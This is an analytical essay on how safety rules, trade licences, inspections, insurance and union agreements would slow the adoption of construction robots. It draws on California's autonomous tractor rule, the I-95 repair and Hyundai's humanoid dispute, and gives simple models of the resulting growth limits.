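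Monarch Tractor, a California company, tried again in December 2021 with a detailed proposal. Each tractor technology would first run for 500 hours or a year with an operator on board. It would then run for another 500 hours, across all four seasons, with no one on board and a remote operator on site. It could move to each new stage only if there had been no accidents or close calls. The tractors would also need signs, emergency stop buttons and sensors, and would have to stop before anyone came within 7 feet.

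Staff at the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board thought the old rule might need refining and recommended an advisory committee. Cal/OSHA recommended refusing the petition because the data were too limited to show that an autonomous tractor was as safe as a human operator. In its draft decision, the board called rulemaking premature and said it would wait for the results of a trial that Monarch was running under a temporary experimental variance. The board rejected the petition in 2022 by four to three.

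The board had made its next step depend on a trial by one startup, Monarch, which filed layoff notices for 97 workers in November 2025. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the advisory committee that the board eventually set up, told The Mendocino Voice that unions wanted data from California workplaces but the law prevented anyone from collecting them. The growers he represents want the rule changed, and his account leaves out data that companies could use from other states or from Californian tractors that keep an observer on board. But the committee found almost no injury data anywhere, largely because accident records don't distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary ones.

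In June 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom appointed a new board chair, Joseph Alioto. In August, Cal/OSHA dropped its opposition to autonomous farm vehicles where no workers are in the danger zone, Agri-Pulse reported. The change helps some growers. Bonterra, a winery in Mendocino County, uses six robots to treat 200 acres of vines with ultraviolet light at night, although a person in the field still controls them.

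The board created the advisory committee in November 2024. Unions, growers, manufacturers and engineers took part, and the union side included a representative of Operating Engineers Local 3, whose union also claims construction machinery. In late 2025, staff offered four options:

- allow only small, slow robots around people
- require an observer during testing
- approve each machine before sale
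- make no new rule for now

Growers objected that hundreds of applications would overwhelm Cal/OSHA, while worker advocates wanted better data first.

On November 20, 2025, the board declined to vote on the committee's recommendation and told the committee to find a faster solution, according to AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025). AEM said the proposed path could have taken nearly a decade. However, the committee hadn't met since August 2025, and Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees*, a 2026 list, gives no date for its next meeting. By the end of August 2026, the board had published no formal notice of a new rule.

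Another California agency moved faster on a machine that is at least as dangerous. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles began permitting tests of heavy autonomous trucks in August 2026, although the Teamsters union was suing over the regulations. The department already issued staged permits for autonomous cars and could let companies gather evidence on public roads. The safety board was still debating how to allow similar testing in fields where people were working.

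An open field is much like a construction site during early earthworks, with large machines, few people and plenty of room. The farm rule doesn't apply to construction, and the federal construction rules allow an excavator to run with an empty cab. But after a bad accident, a state could adopt a one-sentence rule requiring a driver in every excavator. California's experience suggests that removing such a rule could take many years.

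### The 12-day repair of Interstate 95

On June 11, 2023, a tanker truck caught fire under Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The northbound side collapsed, and the southbound side could no longer carry traffic. The head of the federal highway agency expected repairs to take "single-digit months", according to KYW Newsradio's *Gov. Shapiro issues disaster declaration for I-95 collapse* (2023).

Governor Josh Shapiro declared a disaster the next day. This let the state draw on federal money quickly and let its agencies use all available resources to speed up the work, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Proclamation of Disaster Emergency*. The declaration also released $7 million of state money, Construction Dive reported. The state could bypass many of its usual procurement rules and hire the contractor Buckley without competitive bids, according to The Philadelphia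 Inquirer (2023).

The state didn't suspend everything. Inspection and demolition began at once, and building trades union members did the work. Federal workplace safety law still applied, because a governor can't waive it and Pennsylvania has no state plan for private employers.

Six lanes reopened on June 23, 12 days after the fire. Mike Carroll, the state's transportation secretary, called the building trades workers "the real heroes", according to PAcast (2023). These lanes were temporary, so the 12 days measure only how quickly the state could restore traffic. Crews went on building the permanent highway on either side and were setting its first beams at the end of August, according to PAcast's *Shapiro Administration Marks I-95 Reconstruction Milestone* (2023).

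Pennsylvania's constitution limits a governor's disaster declaration to 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The state House voted 165 to 38 to extend the I-95 declaration until June 2024, which would have kept the project eligible for federal emergency money (TribLive, *Pennsylvania House votes to extend I-95 disaster proclamation until next June*, 2023). The state Senate agreed to extend it only to November 1, 2023 (The Keystone, 2023).

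This is the only construction project among the four comparisons, but it provides little evidence about robots because none of the suspended rules was keeping a machine off the site. Suspending rules on government spending also accounted for most of the time saved on paperwork, and a technology company building with its own money can already hire a contractor without taking bids.

The repair is better evidence about union labor and inspection, neither of which prevented very fast work when the state, the contractor and the unions all treated it as urgent. But Pennsylvania had only one collapsed highway to concentrate on, and it is less clear that inspectors and crews could give the same attention to hundreds of large projects at once.

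### Hyundai's humanoids

In January 2026 Hyundai Motor, the South Korean carmaker that owns Boston Dynamics, announced that it would use humanoid robots, starting at its plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028. Its Korean union warned that "not a single robot" using new technology would enter the workplace without a labor-management agreement, according to Rostain, writing for the labor law site OnLabor.

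By June the Hyundai Motor union was bargaining for guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI. More than 86 percent of its roughly 40,000 members voted to authorise a strike, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026). The union also wanted a bonus equal to 30 percent of the previous year's net profit.

Hyundai Motor's union began partial strikes in July and held its first full-day strike in ten years on August 21. Each member was on strike for 60 hours in total, which stopped the two-shift production lines for 120 hours. Industry sources put the losses at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Hyundai itself estimated the losses at more than 1 trillion won, according to Lee's *Hyundai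 Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026).

Hyundai and its union reached a deal on August 25. On robots, they agreed to discuss employment when Hyundai introduces new businesses, according to *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report based on the agreement. Hyundai also promised to share information on new projects, and said the union agreed that robotics was essential to the company's survival. None of the reported terms gives the union a veto, guarantees existing jobs or delays the robots.

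The union did better on pay and hiring. It valued the package at about 40 million won ($29,000) per member. Hyundai will hire 500 technical workers in 2027 and 2028 and drop ten claims against the union for damages and the seizure of assets, according to *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) in the Korean business newspaper 헤럴드경제 미주판. On August 31, 62 percent of those who voted approved the deal, or slightly less than half of all members.

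권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, call the outcome a compromise that traded the speed of automation for job security. The hiring supports the claim about job security, although 500 people are only about 1 percent of the union's membership. The claim about speed has less support, since Hyundai still plans to start using humanoids in Georgia in 2028. The promised talks may slow the company later, when it wants to bring the robots to Korea.

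The dispute doesn't show how hard the union would fight a robot that was ready to take its members' jobs. Hyundai wasn't about to bring humanoids into its Korean plants, and members were also striking over pay and retirement, so nobody can say how many of the 60 hours were about robots. The union's resistance will be tested when Hyundai does try to bring them in.

Hyundai's car factory workers have permanent jobs with one employer, so they can wait to see what the talks produce. A construction worker may have several employers in a year and may leave a project before the contractor has finished discussing its next robot. Tradespeople therefore have more reason to demand firm terms at the start.

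### What made the rules give way or last

Under economic pressure, unions accepted machines more readily than cuts to the workforce alongside them. West Coast port employers could use machines in a ship's hold but had to keep four men there. East Coast ports can introduce more technology if they also hire workers, and Hyundai is hiring 500 workers while it prepares to use humanoid robots. If construction follows the same pattern, unions will accept robots fairly quickly but keep the number of robots per supervisor low for much longer.

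Compensation worked best when one party could pay and the recipients were clearly defined. PMA had a register of dockworkers, and Hyundai had a list of employees. The owner of one large campus could define the recipients in a project labor agreement. A drywall subcontractor with a single robot has neither the money nor the authority to make such a deal with a whole trade.

The number of people who had to agree also mattered. Governor Shapiro could suspend state procedures by himself in a day, while California's tractor petition needed four votes from a seven-member board and got three. A city's building official can also act alone to approve an alternative building method for one project. Changing a safety standard will probably remain slow even if most people involved support the change.

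Emergency powers were the fastest way to suspend a rule, but also the most limited. Each use followed a visible disaster, covered one repair and ended on a fixed date. A government might call a shortage of data centres or housing an emergency, but suspending safety rules for years would be harder to defend than waiving competitive bidding for one highway.

Competition from other locations most clearly weakened the Hyundai union, whose contract doesn't cover the workers in Georgia. The company can gain experience with humanoids there whatever happens in Korea. The threat of moving hasn't changed California's tractor rule, although farm groups say investment is already going to other states. Like a vineyard, a building can't move once its owner has chosen the site. But just as Hyundai can use humanoids in Georgia, construction companies can move some of the work to module factories, where robots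 face fewer legal obstacles.

The East Coast ban has lasted because the union can stop every major port on the coast at once and the contract fixes the terms for six years. California's rule has lasted without a strike threat because the board wants evidence that is very hard to collect while the rule applies. The exception for empty fields also lets some growers use robots already, so the board is under less pressure to decide the harder question of whether to allow robots that work around people.

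## How much delay the barriers would add to rapid construction

A rule that delays a robot for two years and then lets it work freely has a very different effect from one that permanently reserves a fifth of the work for people, so an estimate of the total delay has to separate four effects. A one-time delay comes before first use, for example while an insurer decides whether to cover a new machine. A repeated wait, such as for an inspection, occurs on every project. An added cost, such as a higher premium, takes money but not necessarily time. A reserved share is the part of the work that a law or contract leaves to people, such as connections that only a licensed electrician may make.

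One barrier can have several of these effects. A crew-size rule adds cost even when workers are plentiful, and when they are scarce it also limits how many robots a contractor can run.

### One-time delays and repeated waits

Suppose robots become common and the amount they build doubles every year. A one-time delay of two years would cut output on any given date to a quarter of what it would have been, but output would still double every year. Each new type of robot may face its own two-year delay. Sites would then always use machines two years behind the best available, but the lag would not grow.

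Repeated waits keep slowing growth, because robots would also build the factories that make more robots. If every new factory starts production $T$ years after the builder pays for it, a simple model gives

$$\lambda = g e^{-\lambda T}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate without the wait and $\lambda$ is the rate with it. For output that would otherwise double every year, $g$ is 0.69. A half-year wait lengthens the doubling time to 1.3 years, a two-year wait to 2 years and a five-year wait to about 3 years. Growth slows a good deal but doesn't stop.

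Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. The estimate assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, from Binder's longer series, starts from today's economy and adds a lag between paying for a factory or power plant and using it. In this model, robots have already replaced human labor, equipment runs day and night, and up to half of output is invested.

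Energy production, which Binder treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, then doubles in 2.6 years with no lag, 4.3 years with a half-year lag and 5.8 years with a one-year lag. If local rules lengthened construction from six months to a year, the first doubling would take a year and a half longer, and the second would take 2.6 years instead of 2.3. Waiting for a permit should slow growth less, because the builder hasn't yet spent most of the money and can apply for the next permit while finishing the current job.

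### The limit set by reserved work

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, robots do their share ten times faster, and a rule reserves 20 percent of the work for people. The people still need 20 hours, and the robots cut the other 80 hours to 8. The job takes 28 hours, so the overall gain is 3.6 times. If the rule reserves only 5 percent, the job takes 14.5 hours and the gain is 6.9 times. In general, for a reserved share $r$ and robots that work $k$ times faster,

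$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{r + (1-r)/k}$$

| Reserved share | Robots 3 times faster | Robots 10 times faster | Robots 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 17 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If a fifth of the work is reserved for people, making the robots another ten times faster raises the overall speedup only from 3.6 to 4.8. Cutting the reserved share to 5 percent would raise it more, even with no improvement in the robots.

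The formula assumes that people and robots take turns. If they can work in different parts of the building at the same time, the group that finishes last determines the total time. Construction is then 5 times as fast with 20 percent of the work reserved for people, and a little over 10 times as fast with 5 percent reserved.

There seems to be no published estimate of how much US construction work is reserved for people by law or contract. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* gives a rough idea of how much different rules would limit growth. It classifies the tasks needed in an economy devoted to growth and finds that 6 percent involve operating machines such as cars and cranes, while 33 percent require movement and manual dexterity. A rule requiring a person at the controls of every such machine would therefore still let output grow about 17-fold, while reserving all the manual work would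 limit growth to about threefold. Machine operation is a much larger share of the work on an earthworks site, so an operator rule would limit output more there.

### Can the freed workers do the reserved work?

Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because those freed from the other 19 tasks can do the remaining one. The arithmetic is right, but trade licences undermine the assumption that workers can switch tasks freely. A drywall finisher who loses work to a robot would need years of supervised work to qualify as an electrician.

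Suppose electricians spend 40 percent of their time on connections that only they may legally make, and robots take over the rest of their work. The same electricians can then wire 2.5 times as many buildings. That limits the whole industry, even if robots do all the framing, drywall and painting. If the number of electricians also grows by 10 percent a year, the limit rises to about 3.7 times the current number of buildings after four years.

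Unions say they can supply the workers. NABTU's *The U.S. Does Not Have a Skilled Craft Labor Shortage* (2026) blames staffing gaps on poor planning by owners and contractors, and counts more than 300,000 apprentices and trainees. If each needs four years and none drops out, about 75,000 finish each year, or 2.5 percent of the three million workers NABTU's unions represent. At that rate, the workforce would take 28 years to double even if nobody retired. NABTU says the training system can expand with demand, which is plausible, but a larger class starting today would not finish until about 2030.

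Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach a much higher limit for the economy as a whole. In their model, cheap automation makes some tasks almost free and all other resources move to the fraction $f$ that nobody can automate cheaply. Output then rises by a factor of

$$f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage of one task holds back the rest. With $f$ at 10 percent and $\rho$ at −1, output rises 100-fold. As $\rho$ becomes more negative, the factor falls towards $1/f$, which is only 10.

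A single building is close to the stricter case, because more drywall can't make up for missing wiring. Its designers can still change the on-site work, for instance by specifying cable assemblies with factory-fitted plugs. Erdil and Besiroglu say they have no good information on $f$ and see no obvious reason within this argument why it should be below 25 percent. At 25 percent, the limit is 16-fold when $\rho$ is −1 and fourfold for a building with fixed proportions.

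### Ten inspections in a 100-day job

Suppose a job takes 100 days, with 90 days of work and a one-day wait for each of ten inspections. Robots that work ten times faster would cut the work to nine days, but the waiting would still take ten. The job would then take 19 days, more than half of them spent waiting.

| Assumption changed | Length of the job |
|---|---|
| None | 19 days |
| Robots work 100 times faster | 10.9 days |
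| Five one-day waits | 14 days |
| Ten one-hour waits, in eight-hour days | 10.3 days |
| Ten three-day waits | 39 days |
| A factory takes half the work and half the inspections, in parallel with the site | 9.5 days |

Keeping an inspector on site saves slightly more time than making the robots ten times faster again.

These waits matter most to an owner who needs one building quickly. A housebuilder can send the robots to another house while the first awaits inspection. Each house still takes 19 days, but the robots finish one every nine days, so a company with three houses under way can keep the robots working all the time. It has more money tied up in unfinished houses, but the waits don't reduce how many it builds.

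Construction can speed up only if the city has enough inspectors. If they can make 200 visits a day and faster building raises demand to 250, the backlog after 60 working days will be 3,000 visits, a wait of 15 working days. Although inspection is a small share of the labor in building a house, a shortage of inspectors could prevent any increase in building until the city hires more or accepts outside ones.

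When permits are slow, robots that build much faster may shorten the whole project only slightly. A housing permit in San Francisco takes an average of 605 days. After that wait, cutting construction from 100 days to 19 shortens the whole project by about 11 percent.

### When an added cost becomes a limit

Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. If a rule requires an attendant on the same wage for every robot, the robot saves no labor cost and never pays for itself. The robot pays for itself in 12 weeks if one attendant can supervise two robots, and in seven and a half weeks if one can supervise five. Going from five robots per attendant to 50 shortens that by only about ten days. Contractors therefore gain far more from the first relaxation of such a rule than from later ones, at least while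 attendants are easy to hire.

The owner of a large data centre may pay for the attendants anyway. If a $10 billion campus would earn 10 percent a year, each day of delay costs about $2.7 million. Giving each of 1,000 robots an $80-an-hour attendant day and night would cost $1.9 million a day. If the robots finished the campus in 200 days instead of 400, the owner would spend $384 million on attendants and earn nearly $550 million by opening 200 days earlier.

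But covering three shifts would take 3,000 attendants, more than all the tradespeople expected on the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Michigan. An owner with enough money for a few such campuses could run short of people to hire while it still had plenty of money.

### Who can change each barrier

The times in the table are rough, and assume that the party with the power to change the rule wants to do so.

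| Barrier | Main effect | Who can change it | How quickly | How a builder might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US safety rules | Added cost of fences or attendants; reserved work for cranes | OSHA or a state agency | Usually years | People-free site; a state without an extra rule |
| EU machine certification | One-time delay for each design | EU legislators; the maker can change the design | Years for the law, months for a design | Safety sensors with fixed rules |
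| Permits and hold points | Repeated wait | City or state | Days to hire an outside inspector where the law allows it; months or years to change the rule | Factory modules; another city |
| Trade licences | Reserved share | State legislature or licensing board | One to several years | Factory work; another state; dividing the task |
| Approval of a new building method | One-time delay | Building official or code council | Weeks for one building, about eight years for the 3D-printing standard | Standard materials |
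| Liability | Added cost | The firms, by contract; legislatures and courts | Weeks for a contract, years for a law | Indemnity from a company that can pay |
| Insurance exclusions | Added cost or one-time delay | Insurer | Weeks, or until the yearly renewal | Self-insurance or a project-wide policy |
| Disputes between unions | One-time delay, sometimes a second operator | The unions, an arbitrator or the NLRB | About three weeks to more than a year | Agreement before work starts; non-union labor |
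| Crew-size rules | Added cost and reserved share | Union and contractor | At the next agreement | National agreement; non-union labor; factory work |

Safety standards are among the slowest to change. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard.

A builder can't always combine these ways of avoiding barriers. On a people-free site, the machines must stop for every task reserved for a person, so the contractor should group those tasks into one shift. Using non-union labor avoids a union's crew-size rule but not the state's electrical licensing requirement. Building modules in a factory can avoid both, although somebody still has to connect the modules on site.

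A company can realistically build a robot factory in another state, or a data centre if it can find power there, but a city that needs a hospital has to build it locally. Building abroad can avoid US licences and unions, but the builder then has to follow the host country's rules, such as Japan's requirement that autonomous earthmoving machines work in closed zones.

The buildings that matter most to rapid industrial growth face some of the lowest legal barriers to automation. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* describes flat sites near transport, a few designs repeated many times, steel frames made in a workshop, and walls that crews cast on the slab and tilt into place. An official who has approved ten identical buildings should also find the eleventh easier to inspect. The harder part is fitting out chip factories and chemical plants, where electricians and pipefitters do much of the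 work.

### Federal help for AI infrastructure

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and for the power equipment and factories that support them. The order directed agencies to simplify environmental reviews and make suitable federal land available. It didn't change workplace safety standards, state trade licences or city inspections. The December 2026 permitting bill doesn't change city inspections either.

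These measures shorten the wait before construction. Suppose a campus needs two years of federal reviews and one year of construction. Halving the review time saves a year, while robots that build five times faster save almost ten months. With both changes, the project takes about 14 months instead of three years, and reviews take up 12 of those months.

Building on federal land could help a builder avoid a slow city permit office. The lease could still require the usual model codes and an independent inspector. Congress could also override state licence laws for certain projects. But it could not order city inspectors to work faster, because the Supreme Court has held that the federal government can't compel state and local officials to carry out its programmes.

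### Would regulation prevent an industrial explosion?

An industrial explosion is very fast growth in which robots build factories that make more robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robotic factories reproduce themselves about once a year, and eventually nanotechnology allows even faster growth. Most of the barriers to robots would hardly affect the first stage. An electrician who takes instructions from an AI through a headset still has a licence, a union and an employer with ordinary insurance. Construction could therefore speed up considerably before the barriers became a serious obstacle, though inspectors would be busier from the start.

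Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, which summarises an interview with Binder, describes roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". Binder's published calculations don't support a claim that strong. The US data come from an economy that already has building codes and safety laws, so they include much of the cost of compliance. But they don't show what happens when a rule requires a person where the model assumes a robot.

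Someone who shared the interview by Moorhouse (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right about the growth estimates, but Binder separately argues that it would happen because some state or country would always allow robots for the enormous profits. If one US state banned them, he argues, construction would move to a neighboring state. This competition is a good reason to doubt that any one state could stop the growth of robot factories, but a much weaker reason to expect a city to change its rules for apartment buildings, which can't move.

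Erdil and Besiroglu also judge it unlikely that regulation will block explosive growth, which they define as world output rising more than 30 percent above its previous peak in a year. They argue that the economic and military rewards are huge, that governments coordinate imperfectly, and that controls on AI will become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad and skilled workers emigrated despite bans that England eventually repealed.

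The argument about rewards applies to construction, but the one about enforcement mostly doesn't. An AI model can run on a computer that no regulator knows about, but a building stays in one place, needs power and water, and usually can't open legally without the building official's approval. England's experience shows that technology can spread to places without a ban, but it doesn't show that factories can openly defy one at home. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Regulating robots on building sites is more like regulating nuclear power, because inspectors can find the site and stop the work.

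Erdil and Besiroglu list rules that require human supervision among the ways to slow AI's economic effects. They conclude that regulation probably won't hold growth at historical rates for several decades, but under that conclusion delays could still last many years.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, supposes that governments would remove the rules. In the scenario, the United States and China create special economic zones in 2028 for new factories and laboratories, where "red tape is waived" to speed a military build-up. By the end of that year, the factories are producing a million robots a month. Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, separates limits on AI progress from limits on automation, such as the time it takes to build factories and the regulations that the zones are meant to remove.

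US law already allows part of this. The labor secretary can exempt employers from any part of the Occupational Safety and Health Act if that is necessary to avoid serious harm to national defense. An exemption can last longer than six months only if employees receive notice and an opportunity for a hearing. State licences, private contracts and injury claims would need separate action, probably by Congress. A government that believed it was in a military race might well take that action, but commercial pressure alone would be a weaker justification.

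Waiving the rules would leave workers exposed to the dangers the rules are meant to prevent. In the scenario, large numbers of displaced workers move to the zones for high pay, so people and robots would share crowded sites. An excavator would still need the same distance to stop. The AI that directs the workers through their glasses might keep them out of the machines' way, but if deaths were still frequent, a zone would soon have trouble recruiting.

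Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In a guide to their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that better AI can't by itself remove the obstacles to its use, because many of them lie outside the technology. Legal and organisational changes, for example, often require many people to act together. They cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. In May 2026, they again listed regulation among the things that separate a new AI capability from its economic effect.

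California's tractor rule fits this view well, but Bedrock began paid work using excavators with empty cabs without waiting for a new law. Air traffic control is a single national system that has to keep working while it changes, whereas one contractor can start using a robot on one site. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that laws will change slowly, but much of construction doesn't have to wait for new laws.

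*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) discussed the same thesis in May. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, Thompson agreed that AI was affecting jobs slowly, citing average economic growth and unemployment below 5 percent, but disagreed with them about its dangers. Those figures describe an economy with very few construction robots, so they are weak evidence of how fast contractors would adopt a robot that cut a job from 100 days to 19.

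### Estimates for three kinds of site

The table combines reserved work with inspection waits for a job with 90 days of work and ten inspections. It assumes that people and robots don't work at the same time, and it leaves out permits and one-time delays. The shares of reserved work are guesses.

| Site | Reserved share | Wait per inspection | Days without robots | Days with robots 10 times faster | Gain | Gain if robots are only 3 times faster |
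|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote factory with an inspector nearby | 5% | 2 hours | 93 | 16 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Ordinary city building | 20% | 1 day | 100 | 35 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| City building with strict crew rules and slow inspections | 35% | 3 days | 120 | 67 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Additional one-time delays could range from close to zero for earthmoving on a remote site to about eight years for a method that needs a new national standard.

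The barriers block a larger share of the possible gain as robots get faster. On an ordinary city site, robots that work three times faster than people deliver about two-thirds of their possible gain, while robots that work ten times faster deliver little more than a quarter. Builders may therefore see little reason to fight these rules while robots are only moderately fast, and the rules that take longest to change could still be in force when much faster robots arrive.
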